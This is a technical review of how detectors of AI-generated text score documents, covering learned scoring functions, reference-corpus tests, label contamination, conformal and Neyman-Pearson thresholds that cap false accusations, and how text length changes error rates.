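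AdaDetectGPT builds w from smooth curves called B-splines and learns how much weight to give each. Training maximizes the difference between the average values of w for machine and human texts, divided by the standard deviation. The best weights solve a system of linear equations, which usually takes less than a minute. If the developer has access to the model that generates the suspect texts, training needs only human texts, because the machine average can be computed from the model's own probabilities. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, the developer has to use an open model instead.

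In the theory behind this objective, Zhou and colleagues hold the FNR fixed and reduce the FPR. They also prove that the expected FPR exceeds that of the best available w by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of human training texts. This gap doesn't depend on vocabulary size. It is an estimation error in the sense above, and it is small because a curve in one variable has few weights to learn. Having so few weights may also make the approximation error large.

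AdaDetectGPT's reported improvement of "up to 37%" is the share of the remaining gap to an AUROC of 1 that it closed. The figure comes from stories written by GPT-2, on which the AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.935. Later tests by others, and by some of the same researchers, were less favourable. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (Sun and Cai, 2026) used GPT-4o passages from the same benchmark, and Zhou and colleagues included AdaDetectGPT in their 2026 comparison on RAID.

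| Test | Fast-DetectGPT | AdaDetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 stories, probabilities from GPT-2 | 0.897 | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o, four domains, probabilities from Gemma 2 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| GPT-4o, four domains, probabilities from OLMo-7B | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| RAID | 0.862 | 0.688 |

OLMo-7B was the most favourable of the five scoring models that Sun and Cai tried. With the other four, AdaDetectGPT did slightly worse than Fast-DetectGPT. The passages also differed somewhat between the second and third rows, but the gap of almost 0.2 suggests the choice of scoring model matters far more than w. On RAID the learned function made the ranking much worse, so a detector with few learned weights can still fit its training texts too closely.

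### Zhou and colleagues' 2026 detector learns the scoring function itself

StatDetectLLM, which Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026, lets w depend on the token, everything before it and its position, instead of restricting it to one variable. A function this general needs a network, so they fine-tuned a small language model to compute it.

They gathered more than 370,000 human texts from eight domains, with average lengths from a few dozen to several hundred words depending on the domain. For training, they sampled equally from each domain. An earlier trial had shown that a detector trained mainly on one domain did well there and poorly elsewhere. They report that the labelled dataset contained over 10,000 texts, counting both human and machine writing.

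They don't use cross-entropy. With W for the sum of w over a text, training maximises

(average W on machine texts − average W on human texts) / √(variance on machine texts + variance on human texts)

which resembles the statistic of a two-sample t-test. This may look like a departure from the likelihood ratio, but it leads to the same place. If W could be any function of the text, the maximum would be a linear function of Q(y)/[P(y) + Q(y)], which rises with the ratio and therefore ranks texts in the same order. The price is that the result isn't a probability. There is also a mismatch, because the finished detector centres and standardises the score as AdaDetectGPT does, whereas training optimises the plain sum.

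On held-out texts from the eight training domains, the detector's average AUROC was above 0.99. At a target FPR of 1%, it caught between 83% (finance) and 99% (government reports) of machine texts. On RAID, it caught only 45% at the same target, as reported earlier, so the near-perfect result evidently depends partly on test texts resembling the training texts.

### Likelihood-array regression

Detectors usually use each token's probability given all the text before it. Sun and Cai's likelihood-array regression gets more information from the same language model, without modifying it, by also using the token's probability given only the previous token, the previous two tokens, and so on. A text of 200 tokens has 199 ordinary probabilities but 19,900 when the shorter contexts are included, and these form a triangular array.

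For each combination the method records five quantities:

- the token's log-probability
- the gain in log-probability over having no context at all
- each of these two measured against what the model expected at that point
- how quickly the token becomes more predictable as the context grows

It then places the results on a common grid of context length and position in the text, so that texts of different lengths can be compared. A logistic regression trained with cross-entropy learns a weight for each region of the grid. The basic version has 7,344 features, and a penalty on large weights keeps the weights small even when there are fewer texts than features.

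The data were 600 human passages and 600 GPT-4o continuations from fiction, news, essays and reviews. Trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest, the basic version had an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.996, depending on the scoring model. With 100 labelled texts, the median AUROC was 0.956. The same regression restricted to full-context probabilities had an AUROC of 0.860, so most of the benefit comes from the shorter contexts.

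StatDetectLLM scored 0.980 on these passages without training on them. The regression had trained on text from the same four domains and the same generator, so its small lead is hard to interpret. The regression's clearer advantage is that a developer with 100 examples from one setting can fit it without retraining a language model, though computing the array takes much longer than scoring the text once.

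A richer version of the regression adds 6,144 features made from pairs of probabilities for the same token. In principle it can express everything the basic version can. With one scoring model, Qwen3-14B, its AUROC was nevertheless lower, at 0.991 against 0.996. Sun and Cai attribute this to the extra estimation error of the larger model, which outweighs a small gain in approximation. For an idealised form of the richer version, they prove that the squared error in the log-odds can't generally fall faster than

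(log m / m)^(ν/(ν + 1))

where m is the number of labelled texts and ν measures how quickly the finer details of the array fade in importance. If ν is 2, cutting the error to a quarter takes about eight times as many texts, leaving the logarithm aside.

### SurpMark compares a text with two references

SurpMark is a direct descendant of Gutman's test. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, avoid the problem of an enormous vocabulary by replacing every token with one of a few levels of surprise. With the score turned round so that higher means more machine-like, the procedure is:

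1. Run a fixed language model, by default GPT-2 Large, over both corpora and record each token's surprise, −log of its probability.
2. Sort all the values into k groups with k-means, a method that puts nearby values together. The groups are states, from "predictable" to "highly surprising".
3. For each corpus, count how often each state follows each other state. This gives one k × k table of transition frequencies for human text and one for machine text.
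4. Build the same kind of table for the new text, using the same states.
5. Compute the GJS divergence between the text and each reference. The score is the distance to the human reference minus the distance to the machine reference.

After training, the detector keeps only the boundaries between states and two small tables. Language models tend to return to a very predictable token immediately after a surprising one, a pattern that the tables capture and averages miss. Chen and Khisti report that, for stronger models, the overall distribution of surprise is almost the same as for people, but the transitions still differ.

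#### Why the difference in distances is a likelihood ratio

A generalised likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the data. In the first, the new text and the machine corpus share one table of transition probabilities, and the human corpus has its own. In the second, the new text shares a table with the human corpus instead. The ratio is the likelihood of the data under the first explanation divided by the likelihood under the second, with each explanation using the tables that fit the data best. This ratio was 2.4 in the earlier example of a word that appeared in 9 of 20 sentences.

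The log-likelihood of any sequence under its best-fitting table is minus its length times its empirical entropy, the average surprise left after the previous state is known. The log of the ratio is therefore a difference of entropies, which rearranges into the difference between the two GJS distances. The match is exact if the shared table is built by adding the counts from the text and the corpus. SurpMark instead averages their two tables with a fixed weight, which gives a slightly different result when the states occur in different proportions in the text and the corpus.

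SurpMark's proof uses Gutman's GJS, but its definition of the distance divides this by 1 + N/n, where N is the length of the corpus and n is the length of the text. The division changes how texts rank only when their lengths differ. Gutman's GJS gives the evidence per token of the text, while SurpMark's version gives the total evidence divided by N + n. With a large corpus, N + n hardly varies, so SurpMark in effect ranks texts by total evidence, and a longer text gets a more extreme score than a shorter one with the same habits.

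#### How many states

Few states blur real differences, and many states leave too few observations for each transition. Chen and Khisti bound the first error by a constant times 1/k and the main part of the second by a constant times k^(3/2)/√N. Setting the two equal gives

k ≈ constant × N^(1/5)

Because k grows as the fifth root of the amount of reference text, doubling k requires 32 times as much text. The rule balances two upper bounds, which need not be proportional to the real errors, and the constant has to be found by experiment. In practice, six or seven states usually worked best.

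The same shortage of data explains why SurpMark looks back only one state. With six states, Chen and Khisti measured the following on news texts written by GPT-J, an open model:

| Earlier states used | Possible transitions | AUROC, 300 reference texts per class | AUROC, 1,200 reference texts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| 2 | 216 | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 1,296 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
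| 4 | 7,776 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

More reference text helps the longest histories most, but each test passage had only 100 to 200 tokens, too few to fill a table with thousands of entries.

#### Results

SurpMark's main experiments used 300 human and 300 machine texts as references and 150 of each for testing, separately for every dataset and generator. With seven states, SurpMark had an average AUROC of 0.912 over nine open models, against 0.900 for Lastde++, the best competitor, and 0.880 for Fast-DetectGPT. Over three closed models it averaged 0.783, against 0.651 for Binoculars and 0.614 for Fast-DetectGPT. The widest gap was on GPT-5-Chat, where SurpMark scored 0.813 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.434, so Fast-DetectGPT rated human texts as more machine-like than machine texts more often than not.

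With 150 texts per class, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026. SurpMark's lead on open models could therefore easily be chance in any single dataset, but its lead on GPT-5-Chat is too large to be chance. SurpMark also had an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars because its references came from the same generator, prompts and dataset as the test texts. Even with this advantage, it caught only half of the machine texts at an FPR of 5% on scientific abstracts from four generators, where its AUROC was 0.867.

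### R-Detect and the trained kernel

*Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Song, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also compares a text with two references, but uses neural features instead of surprise. Its detector, R-Detect, takes the features from OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 text. It measures distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two feature vectors. The squared MMD between two samples is the average similarity within the first, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them.

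R-Detect's null hypothesis is that the text is at least as close to the human sample as to the machine sample. It computes both distances and flags the text if it is closer to the machine sample by a statistically significant margin. R-Detect learns the kernel from the corpora by adjusting it to separate human from machine text as clearly as possible.

R-Detect uses both human and machine corpora because tests that use only the human corpus can flag human writing as machine-generated. MPP, an earlier detector, tests only whether a text differs from known human writing. After training on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, it flagged 10% of human answers from HC3 but 88% of those from another benchmark, TruthfulQA. R-Detect flagged none in either case and had an AUROC of 1.00.

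Song and colleagues attribute their detector's performance to comparing texts with both corpora, but their results suggest that the trained kernel matters at least as much. Without the trained kernel, the same relative test flagged 98% of the human TruthfulQA answers as machine-generated, and a relative version of MPP flagged 96%.

R-Detect did much worse in Chen and Khisti's experiments, with an average AUROC of 0.68 on open models and 0.70 on closed ones. The most likely reason is that their task was harder. Song and colleagues tested 512 tokens at a time and used question-and-answer collections in which ChatGPT's style is distinctive. Chen and Khisti used passages less than half as long, and the machine-written ones continued the opening of a human text.

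### Two compressors

A detector can use data compression instead of a neural network. A compressor gives shorter codes to more likely symbols, ideally −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p. The developer builds one compression model from the human corpus and one from the machine corpus. The detector encodes a new text with both models and assigns it to the class whose model gives the shorter code. AIDetx uses this design with finite-context models, which count how often each symbol follows the few symbols before it.

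The length of the human code minus the length of the machine code is the base-2 logarithm of an estimated likelihood ratio. If an essay of 2,000 characters takes 2.10 bits per character with the human model and 2.05 with the machine model, the codes are 4,200 and 4,100 bits long, and the estimated ratio is 2¹⁰⁰. That ratio is not credible because both models describe English badly and their errors add up over the text. The difference is therefore useful as a score but not as a probability.

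Choosing the class with the shorter code also sets the threshold at zero difference, which is fair only if the two corpora are equally informative. If the human corpus is smaller, the human model is trained on fewer contexts and uses more bits than necessary on every text, including human ones, which biases the detector towards "machine". Finite-context models also face the shortage of counts that limits SurpMark, so a longer context isn't always better.

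### Pairing texts and removing cues

All of these designs can learn unintended differences between the corpora, such as topic. Suppose 60% of the machine texts and 20% of the human texts are about finance. A well-trained classifier then triples the likelihood ratio of every finance essay. This adjustment is correct for texts drawn from the corpora, but it wrongly counts against a student who writes about banks.

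Developers try to prevent this by pairing each human text with a machine-generated one. Chen and Khisti gave each generator the first 30 tokens of a human text and had it write the rest. Sun and Cai used passages that GPT-4o had continued from the first 120 tokens of a human text, following an instruction suited to the domain. They also cut both texts in each pair to the same length to remove length as a cue, and never split a pair between the training and test data.

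Pairing human and machine texts equalises their topics but not their formatting. A human text from a website may contain stray line breaks, and a chatbot's answer may contain special symbols. Zhou and colleagues removed control characters, extra spaces and line breaks, special tokens and duplicates before training. Cleaning must treat both corpora alike, or it introduces a new difference that the detector can learn.

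Pairing also can't remove differences in what the scoring model has seen before. Human passages in public benchmarks are often years old, so a recent language model may have trained on them, while newly generated passages are almost certainly new to it. This signal can be strong. When Sun and Cai used the same regression to decide whether a text was in a model's training data, the richer version reached an AUROC of up to 0.983 on Wikipedia texts that differed in whether the model could have trained on them. Their detector of machine text may therefore succeed partly by recognising old human passages, which would not help it with a student's new essay. Chen and Khisti warn that familiarity can also have the opposite effect, making a human text look more machine-like by smoothing its pattern of surprise.

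### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Since ChatGPT's release, a corpus of "human" web text may contain machine text. If a share ε of the human corpus really comes from Q, a perfectly trained classifier learns the ratio

R′ = R / (1 − ε + εR)

instead of the true ratio R. R′ rises with R, so the ranking of texts survives, but it can never exceed 1/ε. With 2% contamination the largest possible ratio is 50, and no text can score above 0.98. The harm is greater if the developer uses the same corpus to choose a threshold. Allowing 1% of these "human" texts to score above it would limit the TPR to 50%, because the hidden machine texts alone make up 2% of the corpus. The cut-off of November 2022 that Zhou and colleagues chose for their human texts avoids nearly all of this.

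Human text in the machine corpus has a similar effect. If its share is α, the classifier learns α + (1 − α)R, which again preserves the ranking. Both results hold only if the labelling errors are random and the network learns the probabilities rather than memorising the mislabelled examples.

Ambiguous labels are more common for some kinds of writing than others. When a developer asks a model to polish human paragraphs and labels the results "machine", the paragraphs that needed little polishing are still almost entirely human prose. Training on them raises the detector's machine scores for similar writing, so people who write that way are more likely to be falsely accused of using a model.

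*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* treats such labels as inexact. It joins several short texts with the same label and trains the detector through a second model, the supervisor, which classifies the longer text. If half of all short machine texts are indistinguishable from human ones, only about one in a thousand groups of ten machine texts consists entirely of such texts, so the label "machine" is far more reliable for the group than for its members. Joining texts helps when a short text offers too little evidence to justify its label, but not when people disagree about whether a polished paragraph should count as machine-written, because they would still disagree about ten such paragraphs joined together.

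## Setting the threshold to limit false accusations

A trained detector gives every text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which to flag it. Many developers use 0.5, or whichever threshold did best in their own tests. Neither choice limits the false positive rate. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested two detectors at their default thresholds on RealDet, a collection of texts from 15 domains. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 9.8% of the human texts and Binoculars flagged 7.7%.

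The same threshold can also give different false-positive rates for different detectors. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains two detectors from the same language model, with the same web documents and labels. ProseLens takes the document as input. IdeaLens takes an outline of it, because its purpose is to judge whether a model supplied the ideas. The threshold that flags 1% of human documents is 0.395 for ProseLens and 0.863 for IdeaLens. At 0.5, ProseLens would flag fewer than 1% of human documents, and IdeaLens would flag more than 1%.

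Turning the scores into better probabilities doesn't solve this. Zhu and colleagues tried two standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and the FPR was still between 6.5% and 8.8%. A probability depends on both human and machine texts, but the FPR depends only on how high human texts score, so a developer who wants to cap it has to look at the scores of human texts.

To set the threshold, the developer needs a calibration set of m texts, all written by humans and none used to train the detector or choose between versions of it. Training adjusts the detector to give its human training texts low scores. New human texts will tend to score higher, so a threshold based on the training texts would be too low. Zhou and colleagues point out that most detectors only classify texts and have no threshold that controls the FPR. Their website lets users choose the target FPR, which is 5%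 by default.

### The conformal p-value

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, compares a new text's score with the scores in the calibration set:

p = (1 + number of calibration texts scoring at least as high) / (m + 1)

Suppose 11 of 999 calibration essays score at least as high as a student's essay. Then p = 12/1,000 = 1.2%, so the detector flags the essay under a cap of 5% but not under a cap of 1%.

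Flagging a text whenever p is at most a keeps the FPR at or below a, provided that the calibration texts and the new human text are exchangeable. This means that every order of the m + 1 texts is equally probable, as it is when they are independent draws from one source. The proof has three steps:

1. For each of the m + 1 texts, count how many of them score at least as high as it does, including itself. For the new text, p ≤ a exactly when this count is at most a(m + 1).
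2. Call every text with such a low count "extreme". All extreme texts score at least as high as the lowest-scoring extreme text, so its count includes all of them. There are therefore at most a(m + 1) extreme texts.
3. The new text is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so the probability that it is extreme is at most a(m + 1)/(m + 1) = a.

The proof assumes nothing about how the detector computes its score. It requires whole documents to be exchangeable but allows any dependence between the tokens within them, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) emphasises. The guarantee can therefore hold for real prose, where theorems that assume independent tokens may fail. The paper also covers detectors that check a text repeatedly as they process it, which gives a human text several chances to trigger a flag. One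 of its two solutions compares the score at each stage with the highest score that each calibration text reached at any stage.

The p-value is not the probability that a person wrote the essay. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of phishing detection, gives the same warning about legitimate messages and notes that tied scores produce tied p-values. If a detector reports whole percentages and 3% of the calibration essays score 100%, no essay can have a p-value below 3%, so under a 1% cap the detector never flags anything.

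A small calibration set has the same effect, since the lowest possible p-value with m calibration texts is 1/(m + 1). A cap of 1% therefore requires at least 99 calibration texts, and a cap of 0.1% requires at least 999.

### From an average to a chosen confidence

The conformal guarantee limits the FPR only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a university applies the threshold from a single set to every student. With 99 calibration essays and a cap of 1%, the detector flags any essay that scores above all 99. If no scores tie, the FPR averages exactly 1%, but it exceeds 1% for 37% of sets and 2% for 14%. With 999 essays, it still exceeds 1% for about 46% of sets, though it almost never reaches 2%.

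Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 datasets from two known bell curves and, for each dataset, chose the lowest threshold that kept the FPR on the sampled negatives to at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, and choosing thresholds by cross-validation did no better.

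Their solution adds a second number, δ, which is the acceptable probability that the FPR exceeds the cap. The developer sorts the calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

Σ C(m, j) (1 − a)ʲ aᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed over j from k to m

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts out of m. Let t be the score that a fraction a of all human texts exceed. The FPR is above a only if the threshold is below t, which requires at least k calibration texts to score below t. Each does so with probability 1 − a, so the sum is the probability that at least k of them do. This argument holds only if the texts are independent and come from one source, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

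The strictest available threshold is the highest calibration score. With k = m, the sum reduces to (1 − a)ᵐ, and the rule can work only if

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − a)

The table gives the smallest usable calibration sets under both rules, with δ = 5% for the Neyman-Pearson rule.

| Cap on the FPR | Conformal rule | Neyman-Pearson rule, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
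| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

These minimum sizes are enough for the guarantee but make detection worse, because the threshold then depends on the single highest-scoring human text. One odd essay can raise it so far that the detector catches very little. With 299 texts and a cap of 1%, the average FPR under the Neyman-Pearson rule is only 0.33%, so the confidence guarantee leaves two thirds of the university's allowed FPR unused. Larger sets reduce the unused share. With 1,000 calibration texts, four can score above the threshold under the Neyman-Pearson rule and nine under the conformal rule. With 10,000, the numbers are 83 and 99.

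Texts used for calibration can't be used for training. Tong and colleagues use half of the negatives for each purpose. In their simulations, repeating the split and taking a majority vote among the resulting classifiers lowered the FNR and kept the FPR under control, although their proof covers only a single split. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applies the majority-vote version to text classification, using nine splits and standard methods such as naive Bayes.

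### Results on text

Zhu and colleagues tested the conformal rule on seven detectors and four datasets, with a separate threshold for each band of text lengths. For each dataset, they drew 5,000 human texts for calibration, and 2,500 human and 2,500 machine texts for testing. They report that the FPR stayed within the cap at every level from 20% down to 0.5%. The test was favourable because random draws from one dataset are exchangeable by design. They also describe the cap as a limit on the share of future human texts that the detector will flag, which is too strong for any one calibration set. With 5,000 calibration texts, however, the difference is small. For a single threshold with a 1% cap, the random choice of those texts typically moves the FPR by about 0.14 percentage points.

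Good and bad detectors both stayed within the cap on false positives, but their true positive rates differed widely. With the cap at 1%, Binoculars caught 86% of the machine texts in RealDet, Fast-DetectGPT caught 73%, and a score based on entropy alone caught 9%. Calibration only chooses a point on a detector's ROC curve, so it can't make a weak detector useful.

Much smaller calibration sets are more realistic for a teacher. In *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated classes in which the instructor permits some AI editing, so their null hypothesis is that the student used only permitted help, rather than that a human wrote the essay unaided. Their score comes from a watermark test. At a nominal 5% level, the test flagged 4% of essays written without AI but 25.5% of essays in which a model had only corrected the grammar. Calibrating on essays with permitted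 edits removes this mismatch.

The experiment used essays by non-native English speakers on eight topics, with calibration sets of 30, 50 and 200 essays and a 5% cap on the false positive rate (FPR). The average FPR was around or below 5% and approached it as the sets grew. This pattern is expected because p-values move in steps that shrink as the calibration set grows. With 30 essays, the steps are 1/31, so only the lowest possible p-value is under 5% and the expected FPR is 3.2%. The expected FPR rises to 3.9% with 50 essays and 5.0% with 200.

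These averages over topics and repeated draws don't show the risk for an individual instructor. With 30 calibration essays, the theoretical chance that the FPR is above 5% is 21%, and the chance that it is above 10% is 4%. The Neyman-Pearson rule would not set a threshold here, since it requires at least 59 essays.

The TPR depended on how far students went beyond the permitted help. If the instructor allowed only grammar correction, 30 calibration essays were enough to catch nearly every essay that a model had expanded. If the model had also smoothed awkward sentences, the test caught fewer than half of the clear violations with 30 calibration essays, and the rate stayed low with larger sets.

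For small seminars, Xie and colleagues pool essays from different past assignments and give each assignment equal weight. This treats the assignments as exchangeable. With K past assignments, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so capping the false accusation rate at 5% requires at least 19 assignments, regardless of how many essays each contains.

Rajendhran and colleagues calibrated IdeaLens and ProseLens on 80,000 human-written documents, 10,000 from each of eight formats such as news articles, personal blogs and user reviews. They set a threshold only where they expected at least 25 false positives in the calibration set, so the lowest cap they could set on the false positive rate (FPR) was about 0.03%. At that cap, chance typically moves the FPR by a fifth of the cap, while at a cap of 1% it moves the FPR by only about 0.035 percentage points.

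With so many documents, the threshold depends far more on which documents are chosen than on chance. Pangram supplied the "human" labels, and its errors can bias the threshold in two directions. The set leaves out human documents that Pangram wrongly flagged, which makes the threshold too low. It also includes machine documents that Pangram missed, which makes the threshold too high. The second bias may be larger, since on about 10,000 web pages from 2019, IdeaLens flagged 0.01% and ProseLens flagged none, far below the 1% target. However, those pages may have been easier to classify.

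### Where the guarantee stops

The cap on the false positive rate (FPR) applies to each essay separately. If 30 students all write their own essays and the FPR is 1%, the chance of at least one false flag is 26%. Zhu and colleagues oppose using their results as direct evidence for punishing anyone, however accurate the detector is.

The cap also limits only the average FPR across the people in the calibration set. Suppose 10% of students write in a second language, and the detector flags 8% of their essays and 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall FPR is still about 1%. In the classroom study, up to 13% of non-native speakers' essays exceeded a threshold meant to flag 5%, because native speakers' essays dominated the calibration set.

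Separate thresholds for each group can remedy this only if each group has a large enough calibration set. A threshold based on only 5 or 15 essays from non-native speakers flagged nothing. Separate thresholds can also be unreliable on unfamiliar texts. When Rajendhran and colleagues replaced their single IdeaLens threshold with one for each format, the FPR on a set of expert reviews of research ideas rose from 2.6% to 12.1%.

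The guarantee does not hold if future human texts differ from the calibration set. Zhu and colleagues found higher FPRs when they calibrated Binoculars on one kind of writing, such as BBC news or scientific abstracts, and tested it on other datasets. Even with thresholds set for a 1% FPR on 80,000 calibration documents, IdeaLens flagged 4.8% of the human texts in the English part of DetectRL-X, another benchmark, and ProseLens flagged 11.3%.

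A university can try to avoid this by calibrating on recent essays from its own courses, but it has to know that students wrote them without AI, because any machine-written essays among them would raise the threshold. Essays from before ChatGPT don't have this problem, but they are increasingly out of date.

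## How text length changes the error rates

A cap on the FPR also limits only the average rate across the text lengths in the calibration set. A detector can flag 1% of all human texts and still flag a much larger share of the short ones, because a short text gives it less evidence.

### Errors at each length and on average

Let w(n) be the share of texts that have n tokens, and q(n) the share of those texts that are machine-made. Each length then has its own risk,

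R(n) = (1 − q(n)) × c_FP × FPR(n) + q(n) × c_FN × FNR(n)

and the overall risk is the weighted average Σ w(n) R(n). The invented detector below shows how much the average can hide. At every length, 5% of texts are machine-made and both errors cost 1.

| Length in tokens | Share of texts | FPR | FNR | Risk | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.7% | 91% |
| 100 | 15% | 2% | 25% | 3.2% | 66% |
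| 25 | 5% | 12% | 70% | 14.9% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 1.3% | 11.3% | 1.8% | 78% |

The detector's overall risk is 1.8%, well below the 5% risk of flagging nothing. But at 25 tokens, its risk is almost three times that of flagging nothing, and about seven out of eight flags are wrong. Texts of this length make up 5% of the total but contribute 41% of the overall risk.

A detector that used a text's exact probabilities under the machine source, Q(y), and the human source, P(y), would need no special treatment for short texts. If it flags a text only when Q(y)/P(y) exceeds 100, its FPR is below 1% at every length, because the flagged texts have a total probability of at most 1 under Q and therefore less than 1/100 under P. Short texts rarely reach this ratio, so the detector flags fewer of them. Many working detectors lack this protection because they average a score over tokens, which discards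 the token count.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out what happens to such an average when a developer sets the threshold on long texts and then applies it to shorter ones. Suppose the per-token score has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ on human text. The average over n tokens then has a standard deviation of σ₀/√(ρn), where ρ allows for dependence between tokens. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 200 tokens are worth 100 independent ones. Janga and Zhan also assume that the average roughly follows a bell curve. The calculation has three steps:

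1. At the original length n₀, the threshold lies z standard deviations above the human mean, so c = μ₀ + zσ₀/√(ρn₀). For an FPR of 1%, z is 2.33.
2. At a shorter length n, the human scores are more spread out, so the same c lies only z√(n/n₀) standard deviations above the mean.
3. The FPR is therefore 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

At half the original length, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean and the FPR is 5.0%. At a quarter of the length, it is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the FPR is 12.2%. Dependence between tokens does not affect these figures because ρ cancels out.

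In a simulation, Janga and Zhan chose a threshold that gave an FPR of 1% on 200-token texts, then applied it to 10-token texts. This flagged 29.5% of human texts and 52.5% of machine texts. When they reset the threshold to give an FPR of 1% at 10 tokens, the TPR fell to 4.3%. The old threshold therefore caught most of those machine texts only because it was too loose for texts that short.

### How many tokens are enough

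The same assumptions give the shortest text on which a detector can reach a chosen FPR and TPR. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the per-token score on machine text. The minimum length is

n\* = (1/ρ) × [(z σ₀ + z′ σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]²

where z′ depends on the required TPR and is 0.84 for 80%. In the simulation, both standard deviations are 1, the means differ by 0.25 and ρ is 0.54. For a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 1%, the formula gives 298 tokens. The shortest simulated texts to reach that TPR had 300.

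If a university in this simulated world tightened the cap from 1% to 0.1%, the minimum length would rise only to about 460 tokens. If instead the difference between the means were half as large, it would rise to almost 1,200. Longer texts therefore make up for a strict cap much more easily than for a weak score. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves that fewer sentences make detection harder, and its detectors did worse on essays limited to 64 words.

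But extra tokens help an averaged score only if they carry evidence. *When Less is More* (2026) reports a case in which keeping 40% of the tokens improved detection by over 15%. The discarded tokens were the ones that were easy to predict. By the formula, dropping 60% of the tokens improves detection if it widens the gap between the means, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of more than 1.58. *When Less is More* finds that the benefit depends on the model that generated the text, and that easily predicted tokens can hurt detection when that model is weak.

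### When short texts score lower

The drift formula assumes that the human mean is the same at every length, but the average log-probability under GPT-2 was −3.46 for human texts of 200 tokens and −5.48 for those of 10. This is probably because the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict and make up most of a short text.

A threshold set at 200 tokens for an FPR of 5% is far too high at 10 tokens. The simple formula predicts an FPR of 36% at that length, but the version that allows for the shifted mean predicts about 2.5%, and Janga and Zhan measured 1.0%. The detector would wrongly flag few human texts, but it would also miss almost all machine texts, since the same fitted curves give a TPR of roughly 1%.

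Binoculars compares how well two related language models predict a text. As the simple formula assumes, its mean score on human text was 0.899 at every length, probably because both models predict the opening tokens poorly and the effect cancels. A user can't tell which way a detector's scores will drift with length without checking how it scores short human texts.

### A separate threshold for each length

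Janga and Zhan tested three training-free scores: the average log-probability, a similar score based on the rank of each token among the model's predictions, and Binoculars. The human texts came from Wikipedia, AG News and Amazon reviews, and the machine texts from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Janga and Zhan cut every text to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens and aimed for an FPR of 5%. The table compares one threshold set at 200 tokens with a separate conformal threshold for each length.

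| Tokens | FPR with one threshold, log-probability | FPR with one threshold, Binoculars | TPR with separate thresholds, log-probability | TPR with separate thresholds, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 29.4% | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 24.0% | 5.1% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 16.7% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 19.1% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 36.3% | 59.1% |

With separate thresholds, the FPR averaged between 4.9% and 5.0% for every score and length over 300 random divisions of the documents, as expected from the conformal guarantee when calibration and test texts come from the same collections. At 200 tokens, even the best score missed two in five machine texts, a TPR of about 60%.

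The mix of genres changes down the table along with text length. Only 102 of the news articles had 200 tokens, so news made up a third of the human texts at the shorter lengths but 2.5% at 200. Part of the change in error rates may therefore come from genre, which could also explain why the FPR for Binoculars is higher at 100 tokens than at 50. The 59% also depends on the mix, because Binoculars caught 85% of the machine-written reviews but only 42% of the news and 34% of the encyclopedia text. An equal mix would have given about 54%.

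Zhu and colleagues had already used separate thresholds for bands of text length. The bands have to be narrow for short texts. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for everything from 10 to 100 tokens, the FPR of Binoculars was 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. But each band needs its own calibration texts. With six bands, a 1% cap on the FPR and the Neyman-Pearson rule at 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 1,794 human texts, compared with 299 for a single threshold.

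### When to withhold a verdict

A calibrated threshold limits false accusations even at text lengths where the detector has almost no power to detect machine-generated text. A user may read "not flagged" as evidence that a person wrote the text, although the detector would have passed nearly any text of that length.

Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that returns "insufficient evidence at this length". For each length band, the developer measures the TPR on a separate set of machine texts and computes a 95% confidence interval. If the top of the interval is below a chosen floor, the detector gives no verdict on any text in that band. The rule depends only on a text's length, not its score, so the FPR guarantee still holds for the texts that get a verdict.

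With a floor of 80%, the rule withheld every verdict. With a floor of 50%, it allowed verdicts only from Binoculars at 200 tokens, and with a floor of 30%, from all three scores at 200 tokens.

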